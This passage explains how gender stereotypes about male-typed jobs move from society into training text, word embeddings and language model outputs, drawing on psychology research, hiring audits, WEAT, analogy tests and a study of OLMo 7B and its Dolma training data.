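# How gender stereotypes pass from society into language models and classifiers, and into what they produce

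## Gender stereotypes, male-dominated jobs and how machines learn from text

Gender stereotypes are widely shared beliefs about what women and men are like, including which jobs suit them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and much machine translation, learn from very large amounts of text written by people, and that text contains these beliefs. Other systems learn to sort people into occupations from biographies, CVs and hiring records, which also reflect them. The stereotypes can then appear in what the systems produce, such as a translated pronoun, a reference letter or a score for a job applicant. The output does not always match the stereotypes in the data, and some newer models lean towards women where older ones leaned towards men.

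Much of this research considers the case of a woman who holds or wants a job that mostly men do. Psychologists had studied this case for decades before chatbots were available to test, and researchers who test machines have borrowed much of their vocabulary from psychology.

### Agency and communion

Psychologists usually sort the content of gender stereotypes into two dimensions, agency and communion. Agency covers getting things done and getting ahead, and includes traits such as assertiveness, ambition and independence. Communion covers concern for others, and includes traits such as warmth, helpfulness and caring. People tend to ascribe agency to men and communion to women. Heilman, Caleo and Manzi note in *Women at Work* (2024), a review of the field, that people also tend to see women as lacking agency and men as lacking communion. The stereotypes include negative traits too, with men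 seen as arrogant and controlling and women as passive and insecure.

The usual explanation is that people form these beliefs by seeing who does what, which Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2019) describe in terms of social roles in *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed*. If most of the carers people see are women, they infer that women are caring, and they apply that belief even to women who have never looked after anybody.

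*Behind Closed Doors* (2026) argues that people also stereotype women as uncommunal, which gives them another way to explain a woman's success and a reason to distrust her for it. A test that scores machine-written text only for warm and assertive words could easily miss this stereotype.

A descriptive stereotype is a belief about what women are like, and a prescriptive stereotype is a belief about what they should be like. The two involve mostly the same traits. Heilman (2001), in *Description and Prescription*, divides prescriptive stereotypes into "shoulds", such as being kind, and "should nots", which include many of the agentic traits that people admire in men. Proof that a particular woman is forceful refutes the descriptive stereotype in her case, but it also shows that she has violated the prescriptive one.

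### Lack of fit

Heilman (1983), in *Sex bias in work settings*, set out the lack of fit model, a psychological theory of how descriptive stereotypes lead to biased decisions. When a woman applies to run a sales team, for example, the evaluator assumes, only because she is a woman, that she is warm, cooperative and probably not very forceful. The evaluator also thinks the job calls for someone *driven* and *tough*, because it is male-typed, meaning that mostly men hold it or that people think it needs traits they ascribe to men. This perceived mismatch between the applicant and the job is the lack of fit, and it leads the evaluator to expect that she will do badly, before considering anything on her CV.

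The forecast then changes how the evaluator reads the CV, as Heilman, Manzi and Braun describe in *Presumed incompetent*. An evaluator may skip over praise in a reference letter because it doesn't fit what they expect, or put a good year down to luck. Behaviour that looks like leadership in a man looks bossy in a woman. Later, people remember more of what matched their expectations, and sometimes remember things that never happened. The result is a biased judgement, such as a lower rating, no offer or a smaller salary.

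According to the theory, bias against women should grow with how male-typed a job is and vanish in jobs that are not male-typed. Davison and Burke pooled 49 studies in 2000 and found lower ratings for women in male-typed jobs, no bias against women in other jobs, and bias against men in female-typed ones. Heilman and colleagues also cite a large financial services company where women got worse evaluations than men in line jobs, such as sales and operations management, but not in staff jobs, such as human resources.

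Eagly and Karau (2002), in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders*, apply similar reasoning to leadership. They derive two forms of prejudice from the mismatch between what people expect of women and what they expect of leaders. The first is that people see women as less promising candidates for leadership, which is essentially lack of fit. The second is that people rate leaderly behaviour lower when a woman does it, even though the role requires it. This differs from lack of fit because the woman has already shown that she can do the job.

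Both theories depend on how masculine people think the job is, and this can change. Koenig and colleagues (2011), in *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?*, pooled studies of how people picture leaders and found that the stereotype had become less masculine over time. It was also less masculine for educational organisations than for other fields, and for mid-level leadership roles than for top ones.

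### The penalty for breaking the norm

If the woman gets the job and is plainly good at it, low expectations of her performance are hard to maintain, but prescriptive stereotypes can still count against her. When she behaves assertively, or when people infer from her success alone that she must have been ruthless, they see her as violating a norm for women and dislike her for it. This dislike lowers her evaluations, recommended salary and chances of promotion, even though nobody doubts her competence.

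Heilman and colleagues describe the case of Ann Hopkins, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1989. Hopkins had brought in business worth $25 million for a major accounting firm and had more billable hours than anyone else up for partnership. The firm turned her down and told her she was "too macho". Women are also penalized for not doing what they "should" do. They are penalized more than men for refusing to help a struggling colleague, and they get little or no credit for helping, while men do get credit. Among the agentic traits, dominance seems to draw most of the punishment, while being competent or hardworking draws less.

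Neither path operates everywhere. Lack of fit occurs only when the job is male-typed, the evaluator falls back on the stereotype, and there is some room for interpretation. It weakens when the evaluator has clear, job-relevant information, applies the same criteria to everyone, or has to justify the decision. Sales figures, for example, leave less room for interpretation than an impression of whether a person is "forward-thinking". It also weakens when the group includes several women rather than one, because they visibly differ from each other.

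Researchers have found fewer conditions that remove the penalty. It shrinks when people know that a successful woman is also caring, or when they can attribute her behaviour to something other than her character. Women who negotiate on behalf of others, for example, avoid the penalty women face for negotiating for themselves. Heilman and colleagues are wary of turning this into advice, because a woman who acts warm to avoid the penalty helps to sustain the norm.

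An experimenter can vary several of these conditions for a machine as well as for a person. For example, they can provide a detailed or thin CV, and either set exact criteria or ask for "the best candidate".

### What real employers do

Much of this evidence comes from laboratories and surveys. To see what employers do, researchers run audits in which they send out fictitious applications, assign each applicant's gender at random, and count who gets a call back. A similar method, the paired test, is now a standard way to audit language models for hiring bias. It changes only the gender in an input and compares the outputs.

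Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalysed 57 such audits by occupation. On average, being a woman raised the callback rate by 1.2 percentage points, but they argue that this average is close to meaningless because it depends on which jobs researchers happened to pick. The effect varies with the share of women already in the occupation. Their fitted line predicts that being a woman lowers the callback rate by about 3 points in an all-male occupation and raises it by about 5 points in an all-female one. The predicted effect is zero where women make up roughly 37% of the occupation. Single audits can rarely detect this pattern. Only 7 of the 37 that allowed a separate estimate found it at the usual level of significance.

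That pattern is consistent with lack-of-fit theory but does not prove it. An audit records the employer's decision but not the reasons behind it, and Galos and Coppock treat the share of women as a predictor of bias without claiming that it causes the bias.

The evidence that employers favour men in male-typed jobs also looks weaker than the evidence that they favour women in female-typed jobs. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 US audits with 243,202 applications. They found no significant gender gap overall, and again the share of women in a job predicted the direction of the bias, while its pay, prestige and skill level did not. Employers clearly preferred women for nursing and administrative jobs. In engineering, law, manufacturing and maintenance, the estimates leaned towards men, but each was also compatible with no bias. The link between the share of women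 and the direction of the bias was significant for White applicants but not for Black applicants, for whom the data were too limited to support firm conclusions.

Schaerer and colleagues (2023), in *On the trajectory of discrimination*, covered 44 years of hiring audits and found that the preference for men in male-typed and mixed jobs had disappeared by 2009 and, if anything, had slightly reversed since. The preference for women in female-typed jobs did not change. When asked to forecast the results, both scientists and laypeople overestimated the remaining bias against women.

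These findings are compatible, since a straight line fitted across all occupations can slope upwards mainly because of the female-typed ones. But they call for caution about the claim that employers discriminate against women in male-typed jobs. At the callback stage, the evidence for it in recent data is weak. Audits use fictitious applicants, so they cannot measure promotion or evaluation on the job, where the penalty for success would apply.

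### How the beliefs changed between 1946 and 2018

If people form gender stereotypes by seeing what women and men do, those stereotypes should have changed as women entered paid work. Eagly and colleagues tested this with 16 nationally representative US polls, covering 30,093 adults from 1946 to 2018. Pollsters asked whether a trait was truer of women, truer of men, or equally true of both.

The perceived gap in competence between women and men shrank and then reversed. In a 1946 poll, 25% of people said that women and men were equally competent, and in 2018 the figure was 70%. Among those who saw a difference in intelligence, the share who said women were more intelligent rose from 34% to 65%. That group had become small by 2018, when 86% called the sexes equally intelligent, 9% chose women and 5% chose men, according to Northwestern University's *Women No Longer Regarded as Less Competent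 Than Men* (2019).

Among people who saw a difference between the sexes, an average of only 32% across the polls thought women were more agentic, with no significant trend over seven decades. The stereotype of women as more communal grew stronger, with the share choosing women rising from 54% in 1946 to 97% in 2018.

Part of the rise in the communion figures may come from changes in the polls' wording. The 1946 pollsters asked about being polite, being unselfish and handling people well, whereas the 2018 list contained affectionate, compassionate, sensitive and emotional. Polling also moved from door-to-door interviews to telephones to online panels, and the communion trend was no longer significant once Eagly and colleagues controlled for polling method. The competence trend persisted in every check they ran.

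Their explanation is that women moved into paid work, but largely into jobs that reward social skills and less often into positions of authority. Working made women look competent and their particular jobs made them look caring, but neither made them look forceful. Under the lack-of-fit account, this still puts women at a disadvantage for leadership, since people think most leadership roles need agency. A machine that describes women as clever and men as decisive would roughly match the stereotypes in the 2018 poll.

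### How machines learn from text

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from co-occurrence, the appearance of two words in the same sentence or document, so words that appear near similar words end up with similar numbers. If *nurse* appears near *she* more often than *engineer* does, the vectors will tend to reflect that difference without anyone writing a rule for it.

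A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "The engineer said that", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including *he* and *she*. Those probabilities depend on the text it was trained on.

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is the name for the later stages that turn it into an assistant:

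- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers.
- In preference training, people or another model compare answers, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer.
- In training on automatic rewards, a program scores the answers, for example by checking a calculation or running some code, and training reinforces whatever scored well.

Any of these can shift which gender a model assumes, whether or not somebody meant it to.

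A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Given a biography, it might choose among occupations such as *surgeon*, *nurse* and *teacher*. Given a CV, it might choose between *interview* and *reject*. A language model also acts as a classifier when a recruiter asks it for a yes or no answer.

### Four links

The central claim is a chain of four claims: society is biased, so the text it produces is biased, so a machine trained on that text is biased, so the machine's decisions are biased. People often state these as one claim, but each needs its own test.

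1. Society to text. Do the words that people write about women and men match what people believe, or who actually does which job? Researchers can compare counts in a body of text with surveys and with workforce statistics.
2. Text to model. Does a model pick up the associations in the text it trained on? Here the comparison is between those counts and the model's word vectors or probabilities, and the best test is to change the text and train again.
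3. Model to output. Do the associations inside a model show up in what it writes, translates or predicts? They may not, since post-training can suppress them or turn them round.
4. Output to decision. Does the output change who gets an interview, a salary or a job? This depends on what people do with it as much as on the machine.

Evidence for one step in the path from society to a model's output does not establish the other steps. A word vector that places *engineer* near *man* is evidence of what a model learned from text, but it does not show that any woman lost an interview. Inferring the source of a bias from a model's output is just as risky. A model that scores women lower might have learned to do so from ordinary text, from the preferences of the people who rated its answers, or from a company's past hiring decisions, and each source would need a different remedy.

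The training text is also older than the model. It can span several decades and mix beliefs from different periods, so the model's output may not match what people think now, even if stereotypes do pass from society into text and from text into the model and its output.

### Skewed compared with what?

Whether an output is skewed depends on the standard used. The three common standards are equal shares, actual workforce shares, and what people believe.

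The same model output can show a bias against women, a bias against men or no bias, depending on the benchmark. In the United States, 40% of managers are women, according to figures that Heilman and colleagues cite. Suppose a model writes a hundred short stories about a manager and makes the manager a woman in 45 of them. That is five fewer women than an equal split would give and five more than the workforce share would give. It would match people's beliefs exactly if they guessed that 45% of managers are women. This guess is invented for the example, but its direction is plausible, because Eagly and colleagues cite research showing that people underestimate how much women and men work in different occupations.

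The choice of occupation also matters. Women are 40% of US managers but only 10% of chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and either figure could apply to a story about "the boss".

Amplification means that a gender skew is larger in a model's output than in its training data, so it has to be measured against that data. If women were 45% of the managers in the training data, the hundred stories would show no amplification, whatever women's share of managers in the workforce.

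The right reference point depends on the use. The shares of men and women in the workforce make sense for predicting an unknown manager's gender, but much less sense for writing a children's book, and none for deciding whether a particular woman should become a manager.

### Two kinds of harm

A system causes representational harm when it misrepresents a group or leaves it out, for example by making every engineer in its stories a man, or by focusing every woman's reference letter on how pleasant she was to work with. It causes allocative harm when it gives a group less of something, such as interviews, pay or credit.

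Stereotyped text can lead to unequal decisions. A letter that praises a woman's kindness and omits her results could keep her from getting a male-typed job, as the lack-of-fit model describes. But either problem can also occur without the other. A model might write all its engineers as men and still shortlist women at the same rate as men, or it might balance its pronouns perfectly and rank women lower. Measuring stereotypes in a model's text is therefore a poor substitute for measuring bias in its decisions, and vice versa.

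Most studies of either harm treat gender as binary. The pollsters asked about women and men, and the audits signal gender through a first name, a photo or a direct statement. Tests of machines mostly swap *he* for *she*. This keeps the experiments simple, but they provide almost no evidence about non-binary people.

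## How word vectors absorb gender associations

Researchers first measured how models pick up gender associations from text by studying word vectors, which in the mid-2010s were a standard way to represent the meanings of words in a program. Each word had one vector, a list of numbers that stayed the same in every sentence. Language models have since replaced these vectors in most uses, so the results in this section are mostly of historical interest. They are still useful evidence about how associations pass from text into models, because word vectors are much easier to inspect than a modern language model.

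### Why words in similar company get similar vectors

One common method, word2vec, trains a program to guess a missing word from the words around it. *Speciesism in everyday language*, a study that applied the method to words about animals, gives the example of *knife* missing from "please put the ____ on the table". *Fork* and *plate* would fit the same gap. The program represents each word only as a list of numbers, so training pushes words that fit the same gaps towards similar numbers. Another method, GloVe, counts which words appear within a few words of each other and compresses the counts into a shorter list of numbers for each word.

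A small invented example shows how gender gets in. Suppose that a collection of text gives these counts of how often each word on the left appears near *he*, *she* and *work*:

| | near *he* | near *she* | near *work* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *engineer* | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| *nurse* | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| *man* | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| *woman* | 1 | 8 | 4 |

Each row is already a simple word vector. To compare two of them, researchers usually calculate their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

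cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths stops a word from looking similar to everything just because it is common.

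The vector for *engineer* has length 7 and the vector for *man* has length 9, so their similarity is (6×8 + 2×1 + 3×4) / (7×9), which is 62/63, or 0.98. The similarity of *engineer* and *woman* is 34/63, or 0.54. *Nurse* has a similarity of 0.54 with *man* and 0.98 with *woman*.

The vectors for *engineer* and *man* are similar because both words mostly appear near *he*, even though the table contains no count of *engineer* appearing next to *man*. This indirectness helps because direct counts can mislead. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, note that *male nurse* is several times more common in text than *female nurse*, presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender mainly when it is unexpected. Counting those phrases would make nursing look like a man's job, but the vector for *nurse* is still closer to *female* than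 to *male*.

### A direction for gender

In the example, subtracting *man* from *woman* gives (−7, 7, 0). The counts for *work* cancel out, leaving a gender direction that points from *man* to *woman*. A word's cosine similarity with this direction is positive if the word is more associated with *woman* and negative if it is more associated with *man*. It is −0.40 for *engineer* and 0.40 for *nurse*. If the vectors are first scaled to length 1, this number is also the word's projection onto the gender direction.

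Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a gender direction in a popular set of word2vec vectors, trained on Google News articles, that represents each word as 300 unlabelled numbers. A single pair such as *woman* and *man* is an unreliable basis for this direction, because *man* also appears in "oh man!" and as a verb. They therefore took the difference between the two vectors in each of ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. The ten differences were not parallel, but one direction accounted for most of the variation among them, and they used that as the gender direction.

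Bolukbasi and colleagues then compared the vectors for 327 occupation words with the gender direction. The cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.08. They consider this substantial, but random vectors of 300 numbers would average about 0.05, so most of what the word vectors encode about a job has little to do with gender.

The order of the occupations is better evidence of stereotyping than the size of the average. On the simple line from *he* to *she*, the occupations furthest towards *she* included *homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist* and *librarian*, and those furthest towards *he* included *maestro*, *skipper*, *philosopher* and *architect*. Ten US crowd-workers rated whether each occupation was stereotypically female or male, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the positions on the line, where 1 would be a perfect match. GloVe vectors trained on web pages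 put the occupations in a similar order (rank correlation 0.81), so the order is not peculiar to news articles.

Gender can also affect how close two apparently neutral words are. *Receptionist* was closer to *softball* than to *football*, and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of its similarity to *softball* to the gender direction. For *pitcher*, which was also close to *softball*, the figure was about zero, as expected for a softball term.

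### The programmer and the homemaker

The best-known result in this literature comes from analogies. A program completes "man is to king as woman is to" by taking the vector for *king*, subtracting *man*, adding *woman* and finding the nearest word, which is *queen*. When Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced *king* with *computer programmer*, the answer was *homemaker*.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out a problem with this result in *Fair is Better than Sensational*: the standard code never returns a word that was in the question. That rule makes sense for *king*, where a different word is expected, but it excludes *doctor*, the obvious unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to". When Nissim and colleagues removed the rule, the standard method returned *doctor* for that question and *computer programmer* for the programmer question.

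However, this does not show that the vectors are unbiased. Without the rule, the method's accuracy on a standard set of ordinary analogies fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because it repeated a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". A method that does this would probably answer *doctor* even if the vectors were heavily stereotyped. The analogy is therefore weak evidence for or against bias.

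Bolukbasi and colleagues used a second method, which searches for pairs of words that differ in roughly the way *she* and *he* do. Ten crowd-workers judged each of 150 such pairs. At least five of the ten called the pair stereotyped in 29 cases, such as *nurse* and *surgeon*, and appropriate in 72, such as *queen* and *king*. This method cannot pair *doctor* with itself either, because it scores the difference between two words.

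The program's answers also depend on two settings: how close the two words have to be, and how many words it can choose from. By varying these for "man is to doctor as woman is to", Nissim and colleagues got *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife*, *gynecologist* and even *woman*. The original settings give *midwife*. They limit the choice to the 50,000 most common words, which excludes *gynecologist*, at number 51,839. *Gynecologist* may also reflect who the patients are rather than a stereotype about doctors. Similarly, the same vectors complete "man is to doctor as dog is to" with *veterinarian*.

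Nissim and colleagues do not dispute that word vectors contain human biases, but they object to using analogies to find them. This objection does not apply to the projection results, because the projection method can place *doctor* or *computer programmer* midway along the line between *he* and *she*.

### An association test from psychology

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced a more systematic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts. People who associate men with careers, for example, tend to respond faster when male names and career words share a response key. WEAT replaces reaction time with the cosine similarity between word vectors.

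The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the career and family test, X is eight male names, Y is eight female names, A is eight career words and B is eight family words. The first step scores each name w by how much closer it is to the career words than to the family words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

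The second step compares the two groups of names and gives an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

To check whether the result could be due to chance, the test splits the 16 names into two groups of eight in every other possible way and counts how often a split gives a larger difference than the original.

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (effect size 1.81, p ≈ 0.001). Male words were also closer to mathematics and female words to the arts (effect size 1.06), with a similar result when science replaced mathematics (1.24).

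In people, the career and family effect was 0.72, but the vectors were not necessarily two and a half times as biased. Caliskan and colleagues warn against the comparison because their "subjects" are words, not people. The effect size also measures how cleanly the two groups of words separate, and they can separate cleanly even when the gap between them is small. If X is just *engineer* and Y is just *nurse*, with *man* and *woman* as the attributes, the invented counts above give an effect size of 2, which is the maximum. Any two single words with different scores would reach 2 or −2, however close their scores were. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

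Researchers have since run the test in many other languages. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied it to vectors from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and web text in 75 languages, and found the pattern stated in its title.

Caliskan and colleagues also scored 50 occupation words by how strongly their vectors were associated with women, and found a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of those jobs in the US in 2015. They took this as evidence that word vectors contain facts about the world as well as prejudices. But stereotypes about jobs also roughly follow who does them, so the correlation alone cannot show whether the vectors reflect actual employment or stereotypes.

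### A century of text

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compared gender associations in word vectors over time. They used nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American books and other historical text. For each occupation, they measured whether its vector was closer to the average vector of words for women or of words for men. They compared these scores with women's share of each occupation in the census.

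"Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes" starts with the Google News vectors, where women's share of an occupation in 2015 explained about 50% of the variation in occupations' gender-association scores. The correlation Caliskan and colleagues found corresponds to 81%. The two studies used different vectors, occupations and scores, so neither figure is a general measure of how well text reflects the workforce.

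In the historical text, the relationship was weaker but present in every decade. Women's share of jobs explained about 12% of the variation in the weakest decade. A single line fitted to all nine decades explained 24%, and adjusting for each decade separately raised this only to 30%. A given score therefore meant roughly the same share of women in an early decade as in a late one. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards women as their share of these occupations rose.

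The historical vectors also skewed towards men relative to the workforce shares in the census. In every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to male words. A correlation between scores and job shares would not reveal this skew. In the Google News vectors, occupations with equal numbers were close to neutral.

To separate beliefs about jobs from who actually holds them, Garg and colleagues used the crowd-workers' ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. Across the same occupations, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the Google News scores, while women's actual share of the workforce explained 45%. Where an occupation's vector leaned further towards one gender than its workforce would predict, the crowd's rating usually did too, with a correlation of 0.81 between these two differences. In a regression that included both predictors,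 reported in the 2017 preprint, the ratings remained significant but women's share of the workforce did not.

This is reasonably good evidence that the vectors match what people believe about jobs more closely than who does them, although the crowd-workers may not represent the US population. It also fits the lack-of-fit account, in which bias depends on what people think a job requires.

The evidence on personality traits is weaker. Garg and colleagues compared vectors for 230 adjectives with surveys from 1977 and 1990 that asked which gender each adjective suited. The vectors matched the surveys better than chance, but the surveys explained as little as about 10% of the variation in the vectors. Adjectives for competence, such as *intelligent* and *logical*, slowly became more associated with women after 1960, at a rate that would have made them neutral shortly after 2020. In polls analysed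 by Eagly and colleagues, people who saw a difference in intelligence between men and women were more likely by 2018 to rate women as more intelligent. Text may lag behind belief, but the projected date extends a small trend three decades past the data. The gender associations of adjectives for physical appearance did not change significantly over the same period.

### Does a skewed vector make a skewed application?

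Early researchers worried about what would happen when these vectors were used in real products. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search for a computer science PhD student at a university where the students' web pages are identical except for the names. Since *computer programmer* is closer to *John* than to *Mary*, a search engine that uses word vectors might rank John's page higher. The example was hypothetical, but much of the later work on removing the gender direction assumed that less skewed vectors would lead to less skewed applications.

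Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained vectors with word2vec and with fastText, a related method that also uses the fragments inside words. They then made many versions of each, with weaker or stronger gender associations, either by removing certain sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. For each version, they ran WEAT, trained an application on the vectors and measured how much worse the application did for one gender.

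One application was coreference resolution, working out who a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", *he* refers to the physician. A biased system makes more mistakes when *she* replaces *he*. The other application was detecting hate speech on Twitter, in English and Spanish.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no consistent relationship between word vectors' WEAT scores and application performance gaps across tasks, languages and training methods. If skewed vectors led to skewed applications, higher scores should have come with larger gaps. The strongest result was a moderate correlation for coreference with word2vec vectors, and it disappeared with fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation, and in Spanish the gender measures showed no positive correlation.

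The training method could even affect the direction of the gap between men and women. Before any adjustment, a hate speech detector built on fastText vectors had higher precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech) for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, by 10 percentage points. With word2vec vectors trained on the same kind of data, precision was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men.

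One weakness of the study is that its two measures often tested different stereotypes. A WEAT score for men and mathematics may not predict mistakes about physicians and secretaries. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors and took the WEAT words from the application's own test sentences. For coreference, the correlation rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original word lists to between 0.83 and 0.91 with the matched words. For hate speech, it stayed weak even with matched words, at no more than 0.33.

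This correction is important but narrow. Katô and Miyao adjusted the vectors for job words and pronouns, ran WEAT on those same words, and then tested a coreference system that has to link job words to pronouns. A strong correlation is not very surprising when all three steps use the same association. A WEAT score of zero also did not guarantee a fair system, since a gap of about 0.1 remained in the system's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct links it finds.

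These results support the view that models absorb gender associations from text, but they weaken the case for assuming that the same associations will appear in the output. A skew in the vectors can carry over when an application relies directly on the same association. Otherwise, the size of the skew is a poor guide to how the application will behave. Neither study tested a hiring system.

Modern language models also represent words as lists of numbers, but they recalculate them for every sentence, so *nurse* no longer has one fixed position to measure. They learn from gender counts in far larger bodies of text. The evidence on whether their internal associations predict their behaviour is mixed. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an internal measure which had seemed to predict bias in an application explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias when researchers calculated it on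 a different dataset. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), however, found that the gender skew of each occupation kept its direction when researchers adapted large language models with prompts. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), association scores are not a reliable guide to a model's decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that a user's gender could affect a model's internal estimate of their expertise even when tests of its answers showed no difference.

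## How a language model turns gender counts in text into its own predictions

A base model learns to predict the next piece of text, so its gender associations should roughly match those in its training data. If 81% of the gendered words near *engineer* are male, about 81% of the engineers it writes about should be men. Checking this requires the training text, which most AI companies keep private. The Allen Institute for AI published both a model, OLMo 7B, and its training text, Dolma. OLMo 7B has seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Dolma has about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

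Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found in *How far can bias go?* that the training dataset Dolma associates most jobs with men, and that the base model trained on it does so even more strongly.

### Counting gendered words

Thaler and colleagues listed 220 occupations and, for each one, sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it. In the sentences that name the occupation, they looked for gendered words such as *he*, *husband* or *she*. They kept a text only if its gendered words were all male or all female.

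For an occupation o and a gender g, the co-occurrence count is:

C(o, g) = Σ_y Σ_w count(w, y)

Here y runs over the texts that mention the occupation, w runs over the list of words for that gender, and count(w, y) is the number of times w appears in y. Dividing by the total for both genders gives each gender's share:

P(male) = C(o, male) / (C(o, male) + C(o, female))

The skew score, which the paper calls Stereotypical Association, is the distance between these shares and a reference point, in this case an even split:

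skew = ½ × (|P(male) − 0.5| + |P(female) − 0.5|)

If 81 of every 100 gendered words in the texts about engineers are male, the male share is 0.31 above an even split and the female share is 0.31 below it. The score is then ½ × (0.31 + 0.31) = 0.31, which is also the actual score for architecture and engineering jobs in Dolma. A score of 0 means an even split, and the maximum, 0.5, means that every gendered word refers to the same gender.

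The score doesn't show the direction of the skew, so a job with 81% female words would also get 0.31. It also doesn't measure whether the text matches the workforce. If women held 19% of engineering jobs, a text with 19% female words would still score 0.31.

The counting has to be fairly crude with this much text. A gendered word counts if it is in the same sentence as a job, even if it doesn't refer to the worker, so "The nurse handed him his coat" counts towards male nurses. Some job words, such as *model*, *principal* and *mover*, also have other meanings.

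### Which jobs lean female in Dolma

Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. *Homemaker* had the strongest female skew, at 84.8%. The average skew score was 0.25, equivalent to a 75 to 25 split.

The figure of 28 depends on which occupations are on the list. More than a quarter are in the arts, media and sport, with separate entries for *saxophonist*, *trumpeter*, *cellist* and *goalkeeper*, but only one for *nurse*. Each occupation counts once, however many people do it. Weighting the list by employment would probably make it look less male, although the text about many jobs would still mention few women.

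The most skewed sectors were construction (0.37), computing and mathematics (0.32), and architecture and engineering (0.31). Sectors that people associate with women, such as healthcare support (0.01) and cleaning (0.02), scored much lower. Women are so under-represented in Dolma overall that jobs people think of as female come out close to even, so the low score for cleaning doesn't mean that Dolma is free of stereotypes about cleaners.

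The sector scores also seem to hide differences between jobs. The cleaning sector consists of *homemaker*, *cleaner*, *housekeeper* and *janitor*. *Homemaker* alone would score 0.35, so the average of the four scores could not be lower than 0.09, yet the sector's score is 0.02. The jobs were probably pooled before scoring, which lets a female-leaning job cancel out a male-leaning one.

### Why text does not match the workforce

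For most occupations, women's share of the gendered words in Dolma was lower than their share of the US workforce. In management, for example, the score of 0.30 implies that about 20% of the gendered words were female, while women are 40% of US managers. The comparison is rough because this sector also includes farmers, financiers and lawmakers.

One reason for the gap between text and employment is that writers cover famous people far more than ordinary workers, and the famous people they choose are mostly men. Thaler and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. The training text may include thousands of documents that mention one male footballer and none that mention a woman who has worked as an accountant for thirty years.

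The writers' gender probably matters too, though Thaler and colleagues did not test this. People tend to write about their own work and their colleagues, so a website used mostly by men is likely to contain more stories about men at work.

Writers also leave out what they think is obvious. Most sentences about plumbers don't indicate the plumber's gender, and those that do are not a random sample. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that the phrase *male nurse* is more common than *female nurse* for this reason. Conversely, some writers use *he* for a worker of unknown gender. "An engineer must check his calculations" adds a male word to the count without describing a particular man.

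The age and origin of the text add to the mismatch. Dolma is almost entirely in English, but not all of it is American, and its documents from earlier decades describe a workforce with fewer women in many jobs.

### What the base model writes

To see whether OLMo 7B reproduces these counts, Thaler and colleagues gave the base model 23 sentence openings for each occupation. Thirteen were neutral (such as "On a typical day, the engineer"), five described a competent worker, and five described an incompetent one. They had the model continue each opening 50 times under each of four sampling settings, then classified the continuations by their gendered words.

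The average skew score rose from 0.25 in the text to 0.35 in the output, equivalent to a move from 75–25 to 85–15. These are some of the results by sector:

| Sector | Skew in Dolma | Skew in base model's output | Change in women's share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | −7.3 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.31 | 0.38 | −7.1 |
| Management | 0.30 | 0.35 | −5.8 |
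| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.21 | 0.35 | −15.7 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | −12.6 |
| Personal care and service | 0.08 | 0.02 | −5.6 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | +2.7 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | −8.5 |

In architecture and engineering, women's share fell from about 19% in the text to about 12% in the output.

Thaler and colleagues write that the base model "deamplifies" women, meaning that women's share is lower in the output than in the text. Since most jobs already leaned towards men, this makes the male skew larger, which would usually be called amplifying the bias.

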